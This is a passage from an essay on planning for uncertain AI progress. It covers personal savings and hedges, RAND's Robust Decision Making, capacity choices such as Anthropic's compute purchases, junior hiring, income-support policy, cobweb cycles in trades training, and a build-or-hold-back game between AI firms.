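A share is a claim that depends on courts, registries and companies recognising it. Investors can usually take that for granted, but acceleration might change who holds power as well as who earns money. Some people argue that capital would matter more than ever, since money could buy AI labour directly and people without money could no longer use their own labour as their main source of bargaining power. Others think that changes large enough to upend everything else would be unlikely to leave the shareholdings of 2026 intact.

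Ownership could fail in several ways that call for different responses. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes the most extreme short of extinction, in which growth accelerates but AI itself captures an ever larger share of the economy, and people no longer enjoy the results. A small group could also seize control and ignore everyone else's claims, or forged records and cyberattacks could make it hard to prove who owns what.

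Cash and shares would probably fail together in these cases. That risk is a reason to save a little less and put more into things that don't depend on a financial system, but it isn't a reason to prefer cash to shares. Nationalisation of the AI companies, however, would reduce the value of AI shares without affecting bank deposits, which is a good reason to keep the hedge small and spread it over other kinds of company.

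Heavy taxes on AI profits would also reduce what the shares pay. But if the government gave the proceeds to the public, the first worker would lose part of her hedge just when she needed it less. The danger for her is that the state takes the gains and gives her nothing, perhaps because she lives outside the country where the AI companies are.

No one has measured how likely these dangers are. Keeping paper or offline copies of ownership records takes an afternoon and protects against one of the more ordinary ones. Beyond that, the main protection is political, which individuals can't buy with their savings.

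### Resources that aren't investments

Much of what would help someone through a bad decade has no market price. The table gives a judgement of six such resources in each regime, and the basis for that judgement.

| Resource | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed costs | More to save | Easier to retrain | Savings last much longer | Arithmetic |
| Cash reserve | Avoids selling shares after a crash | Covers gaps between jobs | Buys time, but not for ever | Arithmetic |
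| Relationships | Help in finding work | The same, and more as applications become easier to fake | Practical help and company if work disappears | Mostly opinion |
| Health | More years of work | The same | Better odds of living to see the benefits | Opinion about acceleration |
| Reputation | Steady value in one's field | Worth more where AI makes work hard to judge | Uncertain if AI does the work | Opinion |
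| Legal residence | Access to a job market | The same | Possibly a claim on shared AI wealth | Opinion |

Low fixed costs are the easiest choice to defend. In a hypothetical example, someone has $30,000 in cash and spends $3,000 a month. She loses her job and can earn only $1,500 a month, so her savings last 20 months. If she had been living on $2,000 a month, the shortfall would be $500 and the same savings would last five years. Spending a third less makes her savings last three times as long, and it would also have let her save an extra $1,000 a month before she lost her job. This calculation doesn't depend on any forecast of AI progress, but it holds only if prices stay roughly the same.

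The AI shares are meant to pay off if AI progress accelerates, possibly after years of losses. If she loses her job in a crash and has no cash, she has to sell them at half price and then has no hedge left if progress resumes. So the cash reserve should come first, even for someone who is convinced that acceleration is coming.

Todd's advice includes building a supportive community and a network of people who understand AI. One reason to start early is that close friendships take years to form. A friend with a spare room can get someone through a bad year whether AI progress stalls, continues or accelerates, and Todd's suggested plan Z, moving in with a friend, depends on having kept up the friendship. Friends who all work in the same industry are less useful as insurance because they may all need help at the same time.

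Looking after one's health is a good choice in all three scenarios, mainly because it would be a good choice if AI didn't exist. Some enthusiasts add that AI may bring medical advances that greatly lengthen life, so a person who dies early would now miss more years. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but walking more and not driving when tired take so little effort that they are worth doing anyway. Spending thousands on experimental longevity treatments is harder to justify.

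A reputation for honest, careful work should gain value as long as clients find it hard to tell good AI output from bad. But it is less portable than money. An accountant's reputation among local firms won't help her much in another country, and it may be worth little if clients stop using human accountants.

Legal residence could matter more than any portfolio. Todd favours citizenship in a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally, because large-scale redistribution would probably go to a country's own people. In Chen's extreme case, no ordinary savings could make up for being left out of the redistribution. Someone who already qualifies for a second passport should probably apply, since applying requires just a fee and some paperwork. Emigrating only for this reason is much riskier, because it takes years to become a citizen, nobody knows which governments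 would share the gains, and a family that moves leaves many of its friends behind.

Todd also suggests securing a safe place to live outside the cities, in case AI destabilises the world. A worker whose job, friends and doctor are all in a city would lose a good deal by moving out if AI progress stalled or continued steadily, and would gain protection only in some versions of acceleration. Staying on good terms with a cousin in the country would give her some of that protection for the price of a few train tickets.

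## How can organisations plan for all three futures?

Organisations face the same three futures as households, but they can spread money over several projects, negotiate contracts and pay analysts to test a plan before adopting it. The best-documented test is Robust Decision Making (RDM), the RAND method that Mogensen and Thorstad examined. RDM analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail, rather than fitting a plan to a forecast as most planners do.

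### Testing a plan until it breaks

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle of four steps. First, decision-makers state their goals, their options and what they are unsure of. Analysts then run a computer model of each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own assumptions. Next, they search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it works. Finally, everyone compares possible repairs and their costs, and the cycle starts again with the repaired plan.

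In 2005, a water wholesaler in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It hadn't considered climate change. RAND later ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. This happened in nearly 120 of them. The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, but costs were high only when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

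The agency then considered keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap passed a set size. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version plus some early spending on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which left 25. Checking and adjusting therefore prevented about 90 of the 95 failures avoided, and the early spending prevented only about five.

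These results come from a model, and the counts depend on which futures the analysts sampled, as in Doss-Gollin's work on dikes. A plan that runs to 2030 could also fail in the years that remain.

A small firm can do a rough version of this analysis on a spreadsheet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accountancy firm has an income of 100 and fixed costs of 70, mostly a long office lease and permanent staff. Its income would fall by 20 if clients adopted AI quickly, and by 15 if the law stopped requiring a human accountant's signature. Steady AI progress would reduce it by another 3, and accelerating progress by another 6. Three rates of AI progress, two speeds of adoption and two legal outcomes make twelve futures. The firm loses money in the three where clients adopt AI quickly and the signature rule ends, including the one where AI progress stalls.

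A break clause in the lease costs 2 a year and would save 10 in those three futures. With the clause, the firm loses money only if AI progress also accelerates. The partners have also learnt to worry more about the signature rule than about the next AI model. This conclusion depends on the numbers they put in, but they can now debate each number separately.

RDM can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the federal government helps insurers pay for very large terrorist attacks. RAND's analysts varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that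 Congress would pay these owners nothing. RAND found that renewal would save money at almost any other level of payment. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and his colleagues think their analysis contributed significantly, though they are judging their own work.

A finance ministry could easily make the same mistake about AI. If it assumes that no future government will rescue displaced workers, any scheme to prepare for job losses will seem to have costs but no benefits.

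RAND says it uses the method for water, energy and coastal protection. Robert Lempert makes larger claims for it in times of rapid change. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that when experts themselves are sure to be surprised, analysis based on predictions often undermines trust and hinders good decisions. He thinks experts could repair their broken conversation with the public by using several models, learning along the way and involving the public in working out robust plans. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he wants experts to stop asking what will happen and help find policies that turn out well whatever happens.

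No organisation can promise that its plan will work whatever happens. The water agency's repaired plan still failed in 25 futures, even though it was tested with a usable model of rainfall, aquifers and pipes. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI progress affects firms, and how firms affect jobs and tax receipts. Some people want to use RDM for AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. But running a bad model thousands of times doesn't make its results more reliable. For AI, I expect most of the benefit to come from the parts of the method that take little effort: writing down what counts as failure and looking for the combination of events that would cause it.

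### How much capacity should a firm build?

Some decisions require choosing a single quantity, such as how many machines to buy or how much office space to lease. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before she knows how many customers will come. She loses sales if she buys too few and has to throw some away if she buys too many.

One more unit of capacity is worth having if the chance that customers will need it, times the cost of being short, is greater than the chance that it will stand idle, times the cost of idleness. So the firm should build the smallest capacity *Q* for which

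*P*(demand ≤ *Q*) ≥ shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

In an invented example, a firm rents out computing power. Demand will be 100 units if AI progress plateaus (20% probability), 200 if it continues steadily (50%) and 400 if it accelerates (30%). Each idle unit costs the firm 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3. To minimise its expected costs, the firm needs at least a 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% chance of meeting all demand. A capacity of 200 gives it only a 70% chance, so it should build 400. If each unit of unmet demand cost 2 instead, the target would fall to 67% and 200 would be enough.

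| Capacity | Cost in a plateau | Cost under steady progress | Cost under acceleration | Average cost | Average if unmet demand costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 900 | 420 | 280 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 600 | 200 | 140 |
| 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The regime columns use a shortage cost of 3. At that cost, the firm should build for acceleration if the probability of acceleration is above 25%. At a shortage cost of 2, the threshold is 33%. The 30% in the example falls between these thresholds, so whether the firm would double its capacity depends on a cost that it probably can't measure well. It can easily look up the profit on a lost sale, but it mostly has to guess how much it loses when a disappointed customer leaves for good.

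A firm that plans by averages can also miss the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose that, of the shortage cost of 3 per missed sale, 1 is immediate income and 2 is future business. In a plateau, a firm that built 400 would pay 300 for idle machines and earn 100 from the rest, leaving it 200 short in cash. If it had reserves of 150, it would go bankrupt. Choosing by minimax regret wouldn't avoid this, because 400 also has the smallest maximum regret of the three capacities. Minimax regret counts income from missed sales the same as money the firm owes.

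A better approach is to rule out any plan that could bankrupt the firm. With reserves of 150, the firm can survive a plateau if it builds no more than 350. Building 350 instead of the full 400 raises its average cost from 160 to 170, a small increase in exchange for survival. Shareholders who own a hundred firms might still prefer 400, because gains at the successful firms would offset losses from the bankruptcies, but the staff and lenders have much more at stake in this one firm.

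### What happened to Anthropic's plan

Anthropic has faced this problem when buying computing power, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it can use them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so the same growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power and revenue came to $800 billion, no hedge could save the company. He therefore bought much less and accepted that there might be customers Anthropic couldn't serve.

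According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*, Amodei told a conference that the company had tried to plan for tenfold yearly growth but saw 80-fold growth, on an annualised basis, in the first quarter of 2026. Annualised growth of 80-fold means roughly tripling in a quarter (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), while the plan implied growing by a factor of 1.8, so demand ended up about two-thirds above plan. This was enough to make the service less reliable at busy times. Anthropic then rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 chips, which Elon Musk's companies had built for more users than they turned out to have.

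Running short of capacity doesn't show that Anthropic planned badly, because a firm that sensibly builds enough to meet demand 75% of the time will run short the other 25%. Growth also slowed soon afterwards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, a pace of about 4.4-fold a year. Within nine months, the company had grown at rates far above and well below the one it planned for. Sales are an imperfect guide to demand, though, because a firm can't sell capacity it doesn't have. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply.

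If customers use less computing power than an AI company expected, it can use the rest to train its next model. Most manufacturers have no similar use for spare capacity. Amodei gave a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and makes a profit of $50 billion. Its revenue could fall a third short before it lost money. But if it had planned on tenfold growth and got fivefold, it would earn $75 billion and lose $25 billion, leaving it short of cash despite having plenty of computing power for research.

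The company has since committed to far more capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft prospectus for the company's planned share sale, put the total at $518 billion or more over a decade. Other published totals are higher, but they aren't comparable because they mix firm commitments with possible spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, which comes to about $41 billion a year if spread evenly. The company has $131 billion in hand, by thezvi's account, enough to cover roughly three years of those payments with no revenue.

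So a bad year probably wouldn't ruin it, but a long plateau might. Prices would be as much of a risk as demand. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that businesses have so far used AI mostly for basic tasks. They could therefore keep buying more of it for years after the best models stopped improving. But Observer also points out that several models can already do most business work equally well, in which case businesses will choose the cheapest. A plateau would give cheaper rivals time to catch up with the leaders, whose fixed payments would stay the same.

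### Staged contracts and replaceable suppliers

The firm that rents out computing power could avoid much of its dilemma with a different contract. Suppose it builds 200 units and pays a supplier 0.2 per unit for the right to another 200 at the normal price. The fee is 40 in every regime, and the firm's average cost falls to 60, compared with 160 for building 400 outright. In a plateau, it would be only 40 short of cash. The right is worth buying at any fee below 0.7 per unit, so the firm no longer needs to know exactly how much a lost customer costs.

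But the reservation helps only if the supplier delivers, and if AI progress accelerates, everyone will want extra machines at once. With only a 50% chance of getting them, the firm's average cost rises to 150, hardly better than building 400. A reservation is worth paying for only if the supplier has set the capacity aside or would owe a large penalty for failing to deliver.

Organisations can also stay flexible by taking the capacity now with a right to cancel. CNA reports that Anthropic could cancel most of its deals with Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice, unlike its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The xAI arrangement has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the larger deal kept the same notice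 period, Anthropic could cancel for about $9 billion.

Most firms buy AI instead of building it, and the case for small steps is stronger for them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter said they were using agents at least moderately. A firm that doesn't yet know how much it will earn from agents can commit to one project at a time, each expected to pay for itself in a year or two, and agree in advance what result would justify the next.

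An organisation should also be able to change suppliers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic spreads its work over four kinds of chip, partly to depend less on any one supplier. Anthropic's customers have similar reasons to keep a second AI model ready. VentureBeat describes how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after which more than a hundred business customers reportedly expressed doubts about staying. These events were unrelated to the quality of Anthropic's models.

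To be able to switch suppliers, a firm has to keep its own data and tests, and occasionally try them on another model. If this costs 5 a year, and being stuck with a supplier who fails or doubles the price would cost 40, it is worth doing whenever the yearly chance of such trouble is above 12.5%. The tests are useful even if the firm never switches, because the company that deploys a model has to answer for the consequences of its mistakes, as Observer points out.

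### Should firms keep hiring beginners?

A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may have no experienced staff later. The newsvendor rule works here too, except that demand is now lowest under acceleration. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in five years a firm will need 10 new senior people if AI progress plateaus, 6 if it continues steadily and 1 if it accelerates, with the same probabilities as before (20%, 50% and 30%). Training one costs 1 and hiring one from outside costs 3, so being one short costs an extra 2, and having one too many costs 1.

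The target is 2 ÷ 3 = 67%. The firm has a 30% chance of needing only one and an 80% chance of needing no more than six, so it should train six to meet the target. A firm that used to train ten should therefore cut back but not stop.

This answer is much less sensitive to the estimates than the one about computing capacity. Six remains the right number for any shortage cost between about 0.4 and 4. It also holds up against the usual complaint that trainees leave. If a third leave, the firm has to hire nine to keep six, which raises the cost of each one kept to 1.5, but the target only falls to 50%. More than half would have to leave before training just one made sense.

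The outside price of 3 depends on someone else training people, and it would rise if every firm relied on others to do it. Training would cost a firm less if trainees did work that still mattered under faster AI progress. For example, a junior who spends her first year checking AI output with clients in the room costs the firm less than one who spends it on practice exercises.

### Policies tested in each regime

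Governments can't go bankrupt in the same way, but they have to plan for everyone at once. The table gives a judgement of five policies.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience, such as backup systems and rehearsed emergency responses | Useful, because present AI already causes accidents | More useful as agents run more things | Contains smaller disasters, but may not stop the largest |
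| Early preparation, such as draft laws and emergency plans | Cheap and mostly unused | Partly used, with time to revise it | Most valuable, because there is no time to start |
| Measurement, such as expert testers and fast job statistics | Prevents spending on a boom that has ended | Shows which occupations need help | Gives warning, if anyone can act in time |
| Income support that scales with displacement | Costs little | Costs more, but affordable | Essential, and hard to pay for out of taxes on wages |
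| Subsidised training for a fixed list of occupations | Good if the list is good | Goes out of date | Mostly wasted |

The first four are robust, while the training subsidy is a bet on the list.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience their main recommendation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, but someone who expects much faster change can support many of the same measures. A hospital that can run for three days without its computers is better prepared for an outage, whether it is caused by a superhuman AI or a faulty software update.

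Jackson argues that resilience could also be a competitive advantage. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. If AI agents make such accidents common, a country should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the damage. In an invented example, one country adopts AI now, gains 10 a year and loses 4 a year to accidents. Another starts two years later and also gains 10 a year, but spends 1 on resilience and loses only 1 to accidents. Their total benefits are equal eight years after the first country starts (6 × 8 = 8 × 6), and the second country is ahead from then on.

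If AI progress accelerates, eight years may be far too long to wait, because the leader could use a two-year start to build a lead that others can't close. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if progress is steady and accidents are frequent. Firms do not seem well prepared for that either, since only one in five in the Deloitte survey he cites had mature controls for autonomous agents.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies underinvest in resilience because the benefits spread over everyone, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps spare capacity. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file what they would do in a set of emergencies. They could put up bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would cost little if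 AI progress stalled. But companies dislike committing themselves in advance, so a voluntary version would probably fill up with vague promises.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is the best-known defence of early preparation. They think that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that some problems, such as the risk of a small group seizing power, need work before advanced AI can help solve them. A government that doubts their forecast can still, at very little cost, draft a law on who may command automated police or soldiers and settle the main disagreements while nobody is in a hurry.

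Plans need good measurement, which is easy to overlook because it does nothing by itself. Most of the improvement in the California water plan came from checking and adjusting, which a government can't do without reliable figures and staff who understand them. Pay matters too, because AI companies will bid for the same people.

### Income support that grows when it is needed

If payments depend on how many people lose their work, nobody has to predict that number in advance. As an invented example, suppose 100 workers each earn 1 and the government pays 0.4 to each worker AI displaces. AI displaces 2 workers if progress plateaus, 6 if it continues steadily and 25 if it accelerates.

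| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Average at 20/50/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to each displaced worker | 0.8 | 2.4 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 to everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first scheme costs less on average and gives a displaced worker eight times as much. The second has the advantage that no one has to decide who counts as displaced, but most of its money goes to people who still have jobs.

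Paying for the first scheme is the harder part. Under acceleration, only 75 workers still earn wages, so a wage tax would have to take more than 13% of those wages for this purpose alone. A tax on profits or on AI services would bring in more money just when the bill rises, but only if the country can tax the companies that earn the profits, and many countries would have no such companies.

The scheme should cover job loss from any cause. The dispute over junior hiring showed that even careful researchers can't always tell whether AI, remote work or something else caused people to lose their jobs, and a scheme that required claimants to prove AI was to blame would face lawsuits for its first few years. It should also cover people who never got a job, because ordinary unemployment insurance often pays nothing to graduates who have never been employed.

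### Paying for what never comes

The most common objection to these preparations is that they cost money and may turn out to be useless. Sometimes that is right. Say a government keeps an emergency reserve that costs 1 unit a year and would save 20 units if AI progress accelerated. A 30% chance of acceleration within ten years is about 3.5% a year, so the reserve saves an average of 0.7 units a year, less than it costs. To break even, it would need to save nearly 29 units if acceleration came. But if half of its cost went on things that were useful anyway, such as protecting hospitals from ordinary hackers, it would need to save only a little over 14, and the reserve would be worth having.

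A government should usually start with preparations that have an everyday use, then add plans that cost almost nothing to keep. Guarantees are attractive because they also cost little until they are needed. The terrorism insurance law, for example, committed the government to large payments only after a large attack, and income support that expands with need works in much the same way. A permanent agency that would have nothing to do if AI progress stalled is harder to justify or close.

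False alarms waste money. Ord feared they would also damage credibility, and Mengesha notes that they create pressure to relax standards. Some preparations could themselves do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. That policy might be worth its risks if AI progress accelerates, but in a plateau it would protect those companies from competition for no good reason.

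One budget can cover only a limited number of futures. Ten programmes that look robust in a table can all fail in practice if each is only half-funded. A small country that can afford either a good testing institute or a good emergency service, but not both, should build one properly and share the other with its neighbours.

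## What happens when many people or firms make the same choice?

In the earlier examples, payoffs depended on the regime but rarely on how many other people made the same choice. The payoff from choosing an occupation, buying a share or building a data centre usually depends on both, so advice that works for one reader can fail if thousands follow it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 workers choose between office work, which pays 60 however many people do it, and a trade, which pays 80 minus half the number of people in it. With 40 people in the trade, both pay 60 and nobody has a reason to move. AI then cuts office pay to 40. The trade now pays 20 more, so office workers retrain, and each newcomer lowers pay in the trade by half a point. If anyone can enter, people keep moving until the trade has 80 workers and also pays 40, which means the 40 original tradespeople lose as much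 as the office workers did.

If only ten office workers can retrain in time, the trade pays 55. Those ten gain 15 points, the original tradespeople lose 5, and the 50 people still in offices stay at 40. The trade protects its workers' pay only to the extent that something keeps others out, which is why 80,000 Hours asks whether a skill is hard to learn. Rising demand protects pay less than it seems to. If new data centres added 5 points to trade pay regardless of how many people worked in the trade, and anyone could enter, another ten workers would join and pay would still fall to 40.

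The number of people trying to enter the physical trades also depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress stalls, office pay may hold up and few people will want to switch, but if it accelerates, a great many may want to switch at once. Rating these trades as "good" under acceleration therefore assumes that entry stays slow.

### Booms and busts in training

Pay can also fall too far, because people choose a training course based on today's wages and finish it years later. Suppose retraining takes one period, and three workers switch for every point of difference in current pay.

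| | Start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the trade | 40 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Trade pay | 60 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |
| Office pay | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Sixty people train because the trade pays 20 points more than office work, but by the time they finish, the trade pays 10 points less. Some leave, pay recovers, and a smaller group enters. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the shape it makes on a supply-and-demand diagram. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* describes the same sequence for engineers, whose pay may drop below its original level after a rush of graduates.

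The best-known study is Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), which covered the American market from 1948 to 1972. Kuehn and Salzman give two reasons why the model suits engineering. The degree is long and tightly prescribed, so supply lags behind demand, and firms can't easily find substitutes for engineers, so a shortage can raise wages a lot in the meantime. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson reran Freeman's model and extended it to 1986. The model tracked engineering enrolment well over the whole period, and two of the most important influences on enrolment were research spending and engineers' starting pay compared with what other graduates earned.

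Students may be less short-sighted than the simple cobweb model implies. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) agreed that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. But they found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the data reasonably well. According to a National Academies workshop report, a graduate's wage in their model depends on how many engineers there are when she finishes, four years after she starts. If all the workers in the table had thought this way, exactly 40 would have retrained and trade pay would have gone straight to 40, with no bust and no lasting gain from moving.

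The swings are also smaller when people can enter a field without long training. According to an appendix to a later National Academies report, the number of engineers has been able to change within about a year since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. The cycles became faster and the wage changes smaller. Computer science has the same mixture of slow and fast adjustment. Research on such fields suggests that supply responds little at first, because more people have to earn degrees, but a great deal over a longer period (Bound and Morales 2016, *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*).

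A high current wage is a poor reason to start a long course. It helps to estimate how many other people will finish at about the same time.

### Where students and workers are going now

Students' clearest recent move has been away from computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject at American four-year colleges fell 12.4% in autumn 2026, while engineering and health degrees each grew by more than 6%, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). These figures are preliminary and come from 46% of the institutions that report. Over two years, enrolment fell 18.4% among undergraduates and 27.1% among graduate students, according to Rembert's Bloomberg article *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The graduate figure may partly reflect immigration policy, since fewer foreign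 students have been coming to the United States.

Someone who starts a computer science degree now will graduate in about 2030 with fewer competitors than her predecessors had. If AI progress stalls, she could benefit from the kind of shortage that follows a bust. But the cobweb model assumes that demand will last until the smaller class graduates. If AI has permanently removed a third of junior programming jobs by then, a class that is a fifth smaller will still be too large. Choosing the degree because others are avoiding it is therefore risky, since it relies on AI progress being slow.

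People are also moving into trades, though the figures are patchier. VICE's *Gen Z Is Choosing Trade School as AI Threatens White-Collar Jobs* cites national data showing that public two-year vocational programmes grew by nearly 20% between 2020 and 2025, but the pandemic makes 2020 a poor starting point. East Idaho News' *CEI apprenticeship enrollment hits record high* (2026) reports that one college's electrical, plumbing and heating apprenticeships grew from 422 students to 625 in two years. Hsu (2026), in *She went to college to become a social worker*, describes college graduates among the new apprentices, and Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, describes people leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and trades.

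There is much less evidence about work on AI itself. *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work* (Fernando, 2026) counts nearly 80,000 Americans on data science and analytics courses in autumn 2025, but without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether people are rushing into the field.

None of this shows that trade pay has started to fall. Average electrician pay rose 55% between 2015 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *‘Job forever’*. BTPM's *'Great amount' of demand for trades workers outpacing flow of new talent* (2026) reports that an electricians' union leader in Buffalo said the area badly needed more electricians, especially experienced ones. But a surge of trainees takes years to reach that level. WTAQ's *UA Local 400 has record number of first-year apprentices* (2026) reports that a pipe-trades union in Wisconsin took on 139 first-year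 apprentices in 2026, about 40% more than in each of the previous three years. Its programmes last five years, so the larger group will qualify in about 2031, and the shortage a teenager reads about today reflects decisions people made before the rush.

Limited training places may protect those who get in from crowding. The electrical training centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan, gets up to 1,200 applications a year for 30 to 60 apprenticeships, according to FOX 47 News' *Electrical apprenticeship demand grows as industry expands*. Its director says it needs jobs lined up before it admits anyone and looks three to four years ahead, which is close to what Ryoo and Rosen's forward-looking students do. The limit on places resembles the version of the example where only ten can retrain. A private school in New York trains electricians in seven months on average for about $18,000, according to The Straits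 Times. Its graduates still lack years of experience, so crowding would probably lower beginners' pay first. An applicant with both choices should prefer the programme that is hard to get into, and one who is turned away shouldn't assume the quicker route leads to the same pay.

Electricians face another risk that enrolment figures don't show. Part of the current demand for them comes from building data centres, and much of that construction could end if AI progress stalls. Someone who trains as an electrician to be safe from AI may depend on AI companies' continued expansion for her pay. General wiring and repair work would make her less dependent on it.

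### When everyone buys the same hedge

The worker whose wages fell to 40 under acceleration had the best worst-case outcome when she put 30% of her savings into AI shares. If many other people buy the same shares for the same reason, they push up the price, and her money buys fewer shares. Unless the companies' future profits also change, her investment then returns less in every regime.

| Price of AI shares | Best fraction to hold | Worst total |
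|---|---|---|
| As before | 30% | 185 |
| 1.5 times | 45% | 170 |
| Twice | 60% | 155 |
| 2.5 times | no benefit from any | 140 |

As the share price rises, a worker who hedges has to commit more of her savings for less protection. At 2.5 times the original price, 100 of savings buys shares that would be worth only 100 if AI progress accelerates, the same as cash. Chen's asset-pricing model already includes a premium of this kind, so a worker who starts hedging in 2026 may already face one of the higher prices in the table.

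When many people buy the same asset, how far its price rises depends on whether sellers can produce more of it. New AI companies can list on the stock market and existing ones can issue more shares, but both take time. Nobody can make more farmland within an hour of a city, so people who want it as a refuge mostly bid against each other. Price rises for tinned food don't last, because factories make more. Low household bills and good health don't lose value when other people have them too, which is another reason to work on them first.

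A popular hedge can also fall sharply when many of its owners change their minds at once. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October 2026, partly because of fears about AI spending. A weak forecast from the chip maker Intel also contributed, and the S&P 500 fell by only 1.8%, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't test the claim.

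### Two rivals that can build or hold back

The workers in the trade lower one another's pay without meaning to, but large firms know who their rivals are and consider them when choosing. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to build as fast as they can or hold back. The payoffs to one of them are invented, and for simplicity AI progress either accelerates or plateaus.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
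|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: build | 7 | 3 |
| Acceleration: hold back | 5 | 1 |
| Plateau: build | 3 | 1 |
| Plateau: hold back | 5 | 5 |

If both hold back, each gets 5 whatever happens, so this is a robust choice for the pair, but it may not last. Let *a* be the probability of acceleration. If the rival holds back, building is worth 7*a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 + 4*a*, which is more than 5 when *a* is above 1/2. If the rival builds, building is worth 1 + 2*a* and holding back is worth 5 − 4*a*, so building is better when *a* is above 2/3.

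Below 1/2, both companies hold back without an agreement. Between 1/2 and 2/3, each wants to do the opposite of the other. At 60%, for example, a company that builds alone expects 5.4 and the one that holds back expects 2.6, but if both build, each expects 2.2. Each therefore has a reason to be the first to commit publicly to building, in the hope that the other will hold back. At 70%, building is better whatever the rival does, so both build and each expects 2.4, less than half of what each would expect if both held back.

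The outcome also depends on the decision rule each company uses. If a company treats its rival's choice as another unknown, its largest regret is 2 if it holds back and 4 if it builds. Two companies that used minimax regret would therefore both hold back, even at 70%, and get 5 each. If one of them maximised expected value instead, it would build and expect 5.8, leaving the other with 2.2.

These payoffs cover only the two companies. Customers might want them to build, and everyone else might be harmed if they build carelessly. The same table would describe two cement makers that agree to keep supply short, so we can't tell from it whether holding back is good for the public.

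### What the largest firms plan to spend

Spending plans for 2026 show little restraint. The analyst Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compares four companies' plans for capital spending, which is mostly on data centres and chips, at three points in the year. It gives these figures in billions of dollars.

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
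| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
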